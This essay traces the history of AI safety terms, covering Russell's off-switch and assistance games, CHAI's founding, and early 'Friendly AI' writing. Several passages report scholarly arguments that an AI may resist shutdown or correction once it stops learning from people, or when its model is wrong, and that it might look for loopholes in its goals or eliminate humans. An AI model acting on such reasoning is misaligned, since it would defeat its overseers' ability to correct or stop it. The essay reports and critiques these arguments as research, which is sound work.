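- He explains his plan and waits. Harriet knows what the hotel is worth to her, so she lets him go ahead if the value is positive and switches him off if it is negative. There is a 60 per cent chance that she lets him go ahead, and then the average value is +30. There is a 40 per cent chance that she switches him off, which is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

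Robbie does best by waiting and leaving Harriet free to switch him off. Waiting gains 8 more on average than booking at once, because booking has a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss, averaging 20, which she would prevent.

For the general proof, let P(u) be the probability density that Robbie gives to each possible value u of his action. Acting is worth the integral of u·P(u) over all u. Deferring is worth the same integral over positive u only, since Harriet replaces every negative outcome with 0. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever Robbie thinks the action might harm her. This is a case of the familiar result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

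If Robbie is certain what the hotel is worth to Harriet, he can already predict her answer, so he gains nothing by waiting. Asking may also leave Harriet worse off, because it takes up her time. In the hotel example, Robbie should stop asking once the interruption leaves her worse off by more than 8.

Harriet may also make mistakes. Russell said that the more randomly she behaves, the more uncertain Robbie has to be before he defers to her. He thought this was right, since a self-driving car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the motorway. In the hotel example, suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, stopping good bookings and allowing bad ones. Her right answers are worth 18 on average. Her wrong ones are worth −8, because she then gets nothing from the good hotels and has a 40 per cent chance of losing 20. Waiting is therefore worth 18(1 − e)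 − 8e = 18 − 26e. When e is more than about 0.31, this is less than 10, the value of booking without asking, so Robbie will book without asking if Harriet is wrong a third of the time.

The tolerance for error shrinks as Robbie becomes more confident. In the table, the average value of the booking stays at 10 while the range that Robbie thinks possible narrows.

| Range of values Robbie thinks possible | Booking at once | Waiting, if Harriet never errs | Error rate at which he stops waiting |
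|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −20 to +40 | 10 | 13.3 | 20% |
| −5 to +25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the third row, Robbie still thinks there is a one-in-six chance that Harriet will dislike the hotel, yet he overrides her if she is wrong more than about one time in 26. Much of the later argument about Russell's proposal concerns the cases near the bottom of this table.

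### What "provably" covers

"Provably beneficial" describes a research goal, and Russell never claimed that anyone had proved a machine to be good for people. In his 2017 slides, researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot can solve it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the human is better off with the robot. Russell labelled this theorem "desired". Researchers then gradually replace the assumptions with more realistic ones. The proof would apply only to machines designed to solve this particular problem, so it would not cover every AGI that someone might build.

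Two years later, Russell called the phrase "an aspiration rather than a promise" and sketched the kind of theorem he hoped for. Suppose a machine has certain components, connected in a certain way to each other and to the environment, with learning algorithms that optimise certain internal rewards. Then, with very high probability, its behaviour will be worth nearly as much to people as the best possible behaviour of any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. The theorem must hold however intelligent the components become. The standard is the best behaviour the hardware allows because perfect behaviour is out of reach even in Go. The guarantee is probabilistic because learning can go wrong by chance. For example, if a roulette ball lands on zero forty times in a row, the table is probably rigged, but it could be fair. Russell admitted that nobody was close to proving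 such a theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

A proof is only as good as its assumptions, and Russell gave examples of assumptions that turn out to be false. An engineer may assume a perfectly rigid beam. No such beam exists, but the answer is still useful if the real one bends only slightly. Cryptographers have proved that certain systems keep passwords secret, but attackers have read the passwords by listening to the keyboard, because the proof assumed a purely digital process. Similarly, an AI that has been proved unable to rewrite its own code might persuade a person to do it. Russell warned his colleagues not to rescue a failed proof by adding a convenient assumption. He said that the rational human in his own theorems was like the rigid beam, but probably a much worse approximation.

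The main difficulty, which the 2015 agenda had identified, was that "beneficial" had no formal definition to check a system against. Russell and colleagues had also said that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

The assistance game answers part of this by supplying the missing definition. An action is beneficial to the extent that it raises the payoff set by θ, which is what the human wants. This improves on a fixed objective because nobody has to write θ down, so the designers of a vacuum cleaner cannot make the mistake of specifying "dirt collected" when they meant "a clean floor".

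But the definition applies only within the game. The designers still assume that a person has something like θ, that it stays reasonably stable, that her behaviour reveals it in a way the robot models correctly, and that the robot's initial probabilities do not rule it out. In the agenda's terms, much of the difficulty has moved from the requirement to the assumptions about the environment. Russell openly accepted some of this, listing roughly coherent and stable preferences among the assumptions without which "we might as well go home".

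One LessWrong commenter rejected the word "provably" in the 2014 discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*. The commenter argued that nobody can prove one human's values match another's, because "human being" has no more of a mathematical definition than "baldness" does, and that if people's values differ, no machine can match them all. Another member replied that a machine could still serve some combination of everyone's values reasonably well, unless those values conflict drastically. The reply is fair, but it defends a machine that is good enough for most people, while the commenter was objecting to the claim of proof.

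### A wrong model of the human

Ryan Carey examined the assumptions behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), published by MIRI. He accepted that a machine that is learning what people value will obey a shutdown order if the order gives it information about which actions are valuable. But he described cases in which programmers make an error in the set of reward functions the machine considers possible, and the error removes its reason to obey. People want an off switch largely because programmers make errors, so Carey wanted machines to obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module works correctly, so that the whole model doesn't have to be right.

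Russell's book illustrates the problem with an example in which Robbie is certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25¢ and 75¢, but its true value to her is 12¢. He offers her four paperclips for one staple. On his beliefs she should accept, since four paperclips are worth at least a dollar to her and a staple at most 75¢. She refuses, because to her the four paperclips are worth 48¢ and the staple 88¢. Robbie has to treat this as a mistake, and the mistake would be smallest if paperclips were worth 25¢. Each time she refuses, he becomes surer of that wrong value, until he stops asking.

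Russell's remedy was to give every logically possible preference a probability above zero. He acknowledged that this is harder than it sounds, because people care about things designers do not think to list. A robot that weighs only sea level, rainfall and hurricanes might turn the sky orange to improve all three slightly. He suggested that a robot could infer from Harriet's puzzling choices that she cares about some unknown factor, then try to identify it, but he knew of no working robot that did this.

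Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a related difficulty in a 2018 paper, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. The same behaviour fits many combinations of wants and mistakes. Someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing. They showed that behaviour alone cannot show which is true, and that preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem. A robot also needs an assumption about how people go wrong, and a proof that the robot is beneficial would have to include that assumption.

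### A machine that has learned all it can

Yudkowsky objected that a machine that lets people correct it only because it is uncertain about what they want will stop deferring to them once it has learned all it can. He called this the problem of fully updated deference and explained it in an article for the website Arbital. After the machine has used every source of evidence about what people want, it learns nothing more from their attempts to stop it. It may still be uncertain, but it will do whatever scores best on average over the remaining possibilities, and it will have a reason to resist anyone who interferes. If its makers gave it the wrong starting assumptions, it will resist them in pursuit of the wrong goal.

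Russell raised the same question, asking whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring to Harriet, and answered "yes and yes". If Robbie's initial beliefs gave some probability to her true preferences, he becomes right as he becomes certain. Harriet then never wants to switch him off, because he always does what she would have done. If his initial beliefs ruled out her true preferences, he comes to resemble a machine with a fixed and mistaken objective.

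Russell's reply meets the objection only in the benign case. He and Yudkowsky agree about what happens in the other case but differ on how likely it is that designers can avoid it. Yudkowsky thinks the set of possible goals is so large, and human values so complicated, that designers will almost certainly leave something out. Russell treats this as an ordinary research problem of building models that allow for unknown factors. Either way, the off-switch theorem gives the least protection to designers who have got the model wrong, who most need to switch the machine off. The theorem still has some use, because a machine in the early stages of learning would invite correction, and its makers might use that time to find their mistakes.

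The theorem also assumes that Harriet knows at least as much about the hotel as Robbie does. Andrew Garber, Russell and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, presented in 2025. They proved that when each side sees only part of the situation, a robot that shares all of a perfectly rational person's goals will sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less. This case is much more realistic than the hotel, because a very capable machine would usually know many things its user does not.

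### Preferences as the standard

Other critics doubt that machines should serve human preferences, even if a machine could learn them perfectly. In the LessWrong discussion, one member asked for the utility function of an addict who calls his dealer knowing he will feel worse the next day. The member's best answer was that there are two people in the addict, one who decides what he does and one who decides whether he is happy. Another member replied that some function must describe the addict's behaviour, since physics describes it. The first objected that this only redefines "utility function", because a description of what someone does need not show what would be good for him.

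Russell conceded that "preference" is an idealisation, but used it because it makes the mathematics possible. He was most troubled that preferences change, which he called "a serious philosophical challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI". A machine could satisfy people by changing their preferences until they want what they already have, much as the social media software in his example makes its users easier to predict.

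Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two co-authors made the fullest case against the standard in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argued that a ranking of outcomes loses most of what people mean when they call something kind or fair, that some values cannot be compared on a single scale, and that a rational person need not maximise anything. They proposed that an AI should instead meet norms suited to its role, such as general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms.

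A defender of Russell could reply that his concept of preferences covers everything people care about, including fairness and how they reach agreements, so the norms would enter the calculation anyway. But a concept that broad gives a machine little guidance about what to learn. The critics' proposal also has a difficulty, because people who cannot agree about values may not agree about norms either.

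### Larger games and narrower guarantees

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small examples like the hotel. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, reported a much larger one in *AssistanceZero* (2025). A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without being told which house the person has in mind. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to consider one at a time. The researchers extended AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, with a neural network that predicts the person's next actions and the rewards. The resulting assistant outperformed those trained by imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning, and in a test with human players it reduced the number of actions the players needed.

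This is good evidence that the approach can work outside toy problems, but much weaker evidence that it is provably beneficial. The assistant performed well in tests, but nobody proved that it would always benefit the player. The goal was also a building, which is much easier to represent than everything a person might care about.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Russell, Tegmark, Bengio and others, takes a different approach to guarantees. It proposes that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in the model. It calls for "high-assurance" guarantees, the term Yudkowsky had preferred in 2014. The model and the specification correspond to the φ and ψ of the 2015 agenda, so the approach faces the same two dangers, a false model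 and a wrong specification. But the specification can be modest. Proving that a system will not release a toxin is much easier than proving that it is good for people, though it also guarantees less.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) moves further from Russell's original idea. Instead of deriving obedience from uncertainty, it gives the machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and only then doing its task. Nayebi proved that this machine will defer even in the version of the off-switch game where people see only part of the situation, and that small errors in learning the objectives create only a limited risk of violating them. He also proved that if an attacker can alter the machine, no general method can decide whether the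 altered version will ever disobey.

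## "Human-compatible": the Berkeley center and the book

In August 2016 Russell received funding for a research centre at Berkeley to work on his idea of "provably beneficial" machines. He and his colleagues named it the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), and in 2019 he shortened the name to *Human Compatible* for the title of his book. He kept using "provably beneficial" for the technical goal, but most people outside computer science probably encountered his ideas under the newer name.

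### The founders and the money

The university announced the centre on 29 August 2016, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell led it with seven colleagues. The Berkeley colleagues were Abbeel and Dragan, his co-authors on the paper about the game between a person and a robot, and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. Selman, who had helped organise the San Juan meeting, and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell. Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan. Russell expected to add people from economics, philosophy and the social sciences.

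Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, but Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the foundation's decision, which was months away and might well be a rejection.

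Reports differ about who else funded the centre. Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) named the Future of Life Institute and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from TerraSwarm, another research project that Abbeel worked on, named the institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy listed all three as existing supporters of Russell and his students, with about $340,000 from the institute, $280,000 from the agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the trust. It understood that Russell had already allocated most of this money or soon would, and that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funds. It knew of nobody else likely to provide them soon, so without its grant the centre would probably not have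 opened that year.

Open Philanthropy wanted to establish AI safety research as an academic field. Its staff had been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and their impression was that those who succeeded very often funded academic centres. They expected a centre to help newcomers learn about the subject and perhaps choose it as a career, and to let people already working on it spend more time on it. They also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the work a place within machine learning and AI.

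They chose Russell partly for his standing. They thought he was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority they knew of, and "an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field". They were less sure about the centre. They gave a 50 per cent chance that in two years it would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

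The research topics they listed would have been familiar to people who had studied Friendly AI. The topics included learning values from text and video as well as from watching people, and giving a machine goals that involve terms like "health" and "death", which nobody has fully defined and which a machine can only partly observe. The list also covered the effect of human inconsistency on value systems, trade-offs between people, and whether values stay stable in the long run. Yudkowsky had dealt with conflicting and changing wishes in 2004. Open Philanthropy called the subject AI safety, but the founders used neither that term nor "Friendly AI" in the centre's name.

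### What "compatible" suggests

Russell does not seem to have explained in public why he chose "human-compatible". He later described his ideas at length on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) and in *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, an interview with the writer Martin Ford, but gave no reason for the name in either. A LessWrong reader had suggested "human compatible AGI" in 2014, but the earliest known use by Russell or his colleagues is in the announcement of the centre.

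Selman came closest among the founders to explaining the center's name. In *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, an interview for the online magazine Inverse, Carmichael suggested to him that the name implies AI and humanity are inherently incompatible. Selman said that this was people's first reaction. He and his colleagues believed that with proper precautions and research they could "align the interests" of the two and make sure that the technology was beneficial. He thus explained the name through its two main rivals, "aligned" and "beneficial", without saying why the founders had preferred it.

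Carmichael's question also points to a weakness in the name. "Human-compatible AI" implies that there is another kind, just as Muehlhauser's friend had warned that "safe AI" would. Russell would have accepted the implication, because he thought the usual way of building machines would lead to conflict with people once the machines became capable enough.

The founders' other reasons for liking the word can only be inferred from its meaning and from Russell's remarks on other subjects. "Friendly" describes a machine's goals, or at least its behaviour, while "compatible" describes how it fits with something else. Engineers use "compatible" for parts that work together, such as a printer and a computer, without implying affection. The word is therefore unlikely to make people think of a friend, as "Friendly" had done.

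Russell's account of his own theory fits this engineering sense. He told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted researchers to stop thinking about a machine and its objective and instead consider a "coupled system" of a machine and the people it serves. The closest of the few precedents he knew was the principal-agent game in economics, in which an employer has to get work out of an employee who would rather be at home. The employer can do this with pay, which Russell's machine would not need because it has no objectives of its own. But he could think of no other case in which the party supposedly in control is less intelligent than the party it controls.

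He also told Ford that what matters in the long run is "our relationship with machines". Both interviews took place after he had named the centre, so although they are good evidence that the word suited his theory, they are weak evidence that he chose it for that reason.

"Compatible" may also have suited Russell better than "aligned", since two things can be compatible without being alike. He worried that people would take "value alignment" to mean giving a machine the same values as a person, which he thought impossible, partly because people do not know all their own preferences. He had never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he could not say whether he liked it. He told Ford that people do not want machines with "our type of intelligence", since human intelligence serves the objectives of whoever has it.

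The word "compatible" has drawbacks too. A machine that merely left people alone could be called compatible with them, but it would not be beneficial in Russell's sense. Compatibility between people also usually requires both sides to make allowances, whereas in Russell's theory the machine does nearly all the adjusting. He imagined monkeys creating intelligent humans who were completely subservient to the monkeys' interests, and thought the monkeys would be pretty happy with the result if they avoided the dangers of misuse and enfeeblement.

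Russell used the word "enfeeblement" for the loss of knowledge and skill among people who let machines run everything. He estimated that about a hundred billion people have each spent roughly ten years learning what earlier generations knew, a total of a trillion years of study to keep civilisation going. If machines could keep it going instead, people might stop learning. His example was the film *WALL-E*, in which humans living on a cruise ship in space have become fat and stupid. A machine could fit people's daily wishes perfectly and still produce this result. Russell hoped that a well-designed machine would refuse some requests, as a parent tells a child to tie her own shoelaces, but he thought people might overrule it.

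"Human-compatible" does not specify whether a machine should suit people as they are or as they would like to be, a question Yudkowsky had tried to settle in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. It also leaves open which people the machine should suit, and one that is perfectly compatible with its owner could still harm others. Russell said that the case of one machine and one person is relatively straightforward, but that having many people introduces complications social scientists have studied for centuries.

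### Different accounts of one launch

In Berkeley's announcement, Russell described the danger as machines taking instructions literally, and dismissed the evil, sentient robots of science fiction. A domestic robot told to clean the bath might, like the Cat in the Hat, wipe it with mother's white dress, because it hasn't learned that a clean dress is worth more than a clean bath. He wanted robots to learn what people value by watching them drag themselves out of bed and make coffee, and by reading, because almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. He said the centre's main purpose was to ensure that AI systems are beneficial to humans.

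In the announcement, Russell said that AI must remain under human control even if its abilities come to exceed our own, and that this requires "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions", a remark that TerraSwarm repeated. But a reader could understand the examples of the bath and the coffee without thinking about superintelligence.

Open Philanthropy put the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, which it treated as one of several possible global catastrophes. Berkeley staff reviewed the text before publication and evidently did not object to this description. Conn, writing for the Future of Life Institute, described the centre's focus as value alignment. She quoted Russell as saying he was thrilled to attack what Bostrom had called "the essential task of our age". He was evidently willing to quote Bostrom to an audience that already knew Bostrom's work, while at Berkeley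 he talked about housework. He may have adjusted his examples to his listeners, though the people who wrote the announcements also chose what to quote.

Journalists disagreed about whether the news was hopeful or frightening. In the Los Angeles Times article *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, Khan (2016) paired the centre with one that the University of Southern California (USC) announced the same week, and presented both as places for studying how AI can help humanity. The USC centre planned to use existing AI on social problems, for example by finding the people in a network of homeless young people who could best help prevent the spread of HIV. Khan saw that Russell's aim was different and explained it with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved. She also reported that experts did not foresee AI overthrowing humanity.

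Carmichael wrote that Berkeley had joined the institutions trying to stop "malevolent artificial intelligence from destroying humanity". His headline mentioned an apocalypse, although the clearest risk Selman described to him was an arms race in autonomous weapons. Selman also asked to give the positive side, and talked about simultaneous translation and household robots that would let old people stay in their homes. The headline of Olivia Solon's Guardian article, which CHAI lists as *The Rise of Robots* (2016), said to forget evil AI because the real risk was "far more insidious". *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the philanthropy press, treated the grant as a sign of what worried rich people in technology.

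The new name therefore did little to help the center's founders control the coverage, much as "robust and beneficial" had done little for the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

The first version of LessWrong's page on CHAI described it only as a research institute at Berkeley founded and led by Russell. An editor later added that its "stated objective" was to prevent "unfriendly AI" through research on provably beneficial behaviour. Russell and his colleagues had not described their objective that way at the launch; the editor had put it in the forum's older vocabulary, apparently without noticing any difference. This is good evidence that some people who used the old term thought CHAI was working on the same problem, but not that Russell thought so.

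### The title of the book

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* came out in October 2019. The main title describes a relation that sounds comfortable for both humans and AI. The subtitle raises the question of who is in charge, and Russell answers in the preface that people should keep absolute power. Putting "compatible" first may have softened "control", a word Muehlhauser had also worried about, but Russell has not said he intended this.

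Stuart Russell told the Future of Life Institute that he was writing *Human Compatible* for two audiences. He wanted AI researchers to abandon the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, and he wanted the public to stop thinking of AI as "magic juice" that triples the value of a start-up. He thought that *Superintelligence* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0* were harder to follow for people who knew little about AI, and that his book added something because it proposed a solution. He dated the idea to about 2013. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) dates it to 2014, when he was in Paris on his way to a choir rehearsal.

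Russell's tone was not friendly toward colleagues who disagreed with him. In the sixth chapter he collected arguments by well-known AI researchers under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had claimed that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet this does not protect chimpanzees from people. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on the problem.

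Russell suspected that many of these objections came from tribalism, because researchers took any mention of risk as an attack on AI. He told Ford that he had collected between 25 and 30 such arguments and that none of them made sense. Baum had warned that people can react badly to pressure. Russell seems to have relied more on his reputation and reasoning than on a tactful title to win over his colleagues.

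### How readers took it

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander was impressed that Russell had written such a "bizarrely normal, respectable book", and he imagined his mother nodding along without being startled. He wrote that Russell could report aliens landing at the White House in a way that made people agree it was interesting and turn to the sports page. Alexander thought Bostrom had written an openly weird book about the same danger. Russell included the strange scenarios but spent little time on them. He began with Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, and he explained superintelligence through Robbie's errands for Harriet.

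Alexander also valued the book's existence, since it proved that a top computer scientist now thought the subject worth a book. This makes it hard to tell how much of the book's respectability came from its wording, because a philosopher who used the same title and examples might not have had the same effect. Alexander's example of his mother was also hypothetical.

Alexander's one serious complaint was that Russell made future danger sound plausible by connecting it to present harms familiar from the news, several of which Alexander thought the news had exaggerated. He wrote that fake videos had existed for a couple of years without leading to anything much worse than teenagers making pornography, and he cited a study that found social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism. He admitted that Russell mentioned most of the doubts, but thought a careless reader would miss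 them. If Alexander was right, some readers accepted a sound argument for a poor reason. But the evidence on deepfakes and social media was limited in January 2020, so his confidence was premature.

Bill Hibbard, who had worked on AI safety for years, recommended the book to everyone and argued that he had proposed very similar ideas in a 2012 paper (Hibbard 2019, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*). That paper won a MIRI prize for the best work on AGI safety at a conference, but people had largely forgotten it since. He took Russell's agreement as a vindication. He was judging his own work, but his experience fits the view that Russell's standing did at least as much as new ideas or new names to draw attention to the subject.

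The physicist Sean Carroll rephrased the book's title as a task when he named his podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. He told listeners that the motives of artificial agents might be "dramatically at odds with our own", and that Russell's answer was to have machines work out our goals by observing us. This is close to what Russell meant, and Carroll didn't have to explain that the machine is not supposed to be nice. Quanta Magazine was more cautious, noting that the approach depends on robots understanding what people truly prefer, which people have long been trying to work out. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, credited Russell's team more narrowly with clarifying what behaviour researchers should aim for.

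The sharpest critics rejected the assumption behind the title. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for Nature and was not convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. Russell had imagined a robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie did not consider such a machine intelligent. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued similarly in the New York Times that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also have the judgment to avoid such harm.

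If Mitchell is right, a machine becomes compatible with people as it becomes intelligent, without any special science to make it so. Muehlhauser and Bostrom had argued the opposite in their defence of Friendly AI, because a mind can be good at finding the means to any end. Russell has the stronger argument on one point. Mitchell may be right that a capable machine must understand human values, but it could understand them without acting on them, as a successful swindler does. The critics also doubted whether machines would ever reach that level, which was reasonable in 2019 but gave researchers no reason to ignore what would happen if they did.

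### The textbook of 2020

Russell could reach far more computer science students through the textbook he wrote with Norvig than through CHAI. Ford reported that more than 1,300 colleges and universities in 118 countries were using it. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that the first edition, in the mid-1990s, had a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which he described as a little equivocal. It said that people might lose control or enjoy a golden age, and recommended optimism. By the third edition, in 2010, he and Norvig had included more of the views of people outside mainstream AI who worried about losing control, and he named Yudkowsky as one of them. Students could learn about Friendly AI from that edition.

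The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, appeared in 2020, a year after *Human Compatible*. Its first chapter has a section called "Beneficial Machines", which explains the standard model, the difficulty of giving a machine exactly the right objective, and the value alignment problem. The section concludes that machines should be provably beneficial to people. The danger of AI had mainly been a worry raised by outsiders, but the textbook now traced it to a fault in the definition of AI that its earlier editions had taught. Russell and Norvig used "beneficial" in the heading, a word that the Future of Life Institute had made familiar and Russell had since defined, while "human-compatible" stayed in the names of the centre and the book.

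### CHAI and its name in 2026

Open Philanthropy later added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In January 2021 it recommended a further $11,955,246 over five years, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides the money. Together with Open Philanthropy's earlier grant, these come to about $17.7 million. On its original schedule, the last grant would have run out around the beginning of 2026.

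CHAI has kept its name. Its website has a 2026 copyright notice, but the latest progress report in the site's menu covers the year to May 2023, so the site is a poor guide to how active the centre is. Research on assistance games that Russell and Dragan published with younger colleagues in 2025 is better evidence that the work has continued.

Russell has also kept using the phrase in his own writing. *Human Control* (2023) cites his 2021 chapter "Human-compatible artificial intelligence", and *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) cites a 2024 text with the same title. The 2021 chapter opened a volume called *Human-Like Machine Intelligence*, although Russell had told Ford that people do not want machines with their own type of intelligence.

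Others have been quicker to replace the phrase "human-compatible". UC San Diego titled its report on a lecture Russell gave at its Institute for Practical Ethics *A Human-Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. "Human-centred" is a common term for technology designed around users' needs, and it doesn't refer to machines that might get out of control. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes advanced technology, kept his phrase in the title of a recorded talk by Russell, *Human Compatible AI*, but explained it as a way of designing systems that are "beneficial for humanity".

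## Authors who kept writing "Friendly AI"

Some people who promoted the new names also kept using "Friendly AI". Muehlhauser published an article with "Friendly AI" in its title shortly before he asked LessWrong for a better term. Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, used the term in the title of a paper four months before the San Juan meeting. In a popular book in 2017, he used both "friendly AI" and "beneficial AI", with different meanings.

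### The *Think* article and its readers

Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote *Why We Need Friendly AI* for people who might never have thought about the subject. The seven-page article appeared in *Think*, which the Royal Institute of Philosophy publishes for general readers as well as philosophers. *Why We Need Friendly AI* mainly argued that a machine with almost any goal would compete with people for resources. It also explained why people might have little time to react. If computers keep getting cheaper and faster while nobody can work out how to program general intelligence, there will already be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies once someone succeeds, a situation Muehlhauser and Bostrom called a "computing overhang". The copies might outnumber people and think thousands of times faster.

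Muehlhauser and Bostrom also discussed whether people should give way to machines. The economist Robin Hanson had compared a conflict with machines to the ordinary one between generations, in which the young outlive the old and the values of the young win. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested thinking of the machines as humanity's "mind children". Muehlhauser and Bostrom replied that not everyone's idea of a happy family includes children who kill and eat their parents. They added that even people willing to be replaced would have to work hard to get successors that did something more worthwhile than calculate the digits of pi.

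"Why We Need Friendly AI" uses the term "Friendly AI" only once in its body, in quotation marks, just after a sentence about making machines "friendly to our concerns". Elsewhere Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote about "AI risk" and, once, "safe AI". The name hardly matters to their argument, which would be the same under a different title.

The article was also written some time before its publication in 2014. Muehlhauser was already discussing it in a LessWrong thread that began in May 2012, and the most recent works in the article's notes are from that year. He probably chose the title well before he went looking for another name, when MIRI used "Friendly AI" every day, so the 2014 publication is weak evidence that he still liked the term. The title did keep the term in front of new readers. Fermat's Library, a website that publishes annotated papers, has a copy with a note about a decision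 by Musk, Altman and a group of computer scientists, apparently to found OpenAI at the end of 2015.

### Tegmark's physics challenge

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge* is dated 4 September 2014, after Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute and met Russell. He described a Friendly AI as a superintelligence "designed to safeguard humanity and its values". He credited the idea to Yudkowsky and listed *Creating Friendly AI* first in his references.

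Tegmark began with the claim that a machine will try to keep its goals as it improves itself, which he called a cornerstone of the friendly AI vision. He illustrated it with a variant of Gandhi's pill, a brain implant that raises people's IQ but makes them want to kill the people they love. He was not convinced by the claim, because a machine also has a reason to build a better model of the world, and that model may show that its goal refers to nothing. For example, a machine programmed to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven would encourage compassion and church attendance until it understood human beings completely and discovered that there are no souls. Muehlhauser and Bostrom had listed a general form of this problem among their research questions, asking how a machine can keep a desirable goal when its account of what exists changes.

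Tegmark also argued that a machine might fully understand its goal and still reject it. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes by giving them feelings that usually led to children, such as a desire for sex. People now use contraceptives because they are loyal to the feelings and not to the genes. He suggested that a friendly AI might come to see protecting human values as banal, as people see compulsive reproduction, and look for loopholes.

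A defender of Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that people can disregard the "goal" of their genes because it was never their own, and they judge it by the feelings they do have. A machine whose only goal is to protect human values would have no other basis for judging that goal banal. Tegmark's comparison works better for a machine that has learned rules of thumb in place of the intended goal. He gave a reason to expect this, since limited hardware may force designers to settle for an approximation that works only in familiar conditions. The danger is then that the designers never installed the intended goal, rather than that the machine outgrew it.

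The paper ends with the physics challenge. A chess program has a clear goal because the game has rules and an end. A superintelligence might shape the whole future of the universe, and Tegmark argued that a well-defined goal would have to specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But time may not end, and an arrangement reached earlier would probably not last. Concepts like "good" and "meaningful" do not help, because they come from the evolution of one species and a superintelligence might find that they have no rigorous definition.

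A designer could instead write a function that scores how good every possible arrangement is. There are more than a googolplex of arrangements (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and most contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences are little help in scoring them.

Some quantities can probably be defined exactly in physical terms, and Tegmark considered whether a machine should maximise any of them:

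- Entropy, roughly disorder, has an exact definition, but maximising it leads to a uniform universe in which nothing happens.
- The share of all matter that takes the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli* bacteria, imitates the "goal" of evolution.
- "Causal entropy" measures how many future opportunities remain open.
- A machine could also maximise its own ability to predict the future, or the computing capacity of the universe.
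- The total amount of consciousness has a proposed physical measure, but ten billion people in unbearable pain would score higher than nine billion happy ones.

Tegmark concluded that nobody had yet found a final goal that was both definable and desirable. He thought that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could probably achieve it better by eliminating them. One goal on his list is an exception, because a machine that maximised the share of matter in human form would keep humans. That would hardly be a good outcome, since the machine would have no reason to care how they lived.

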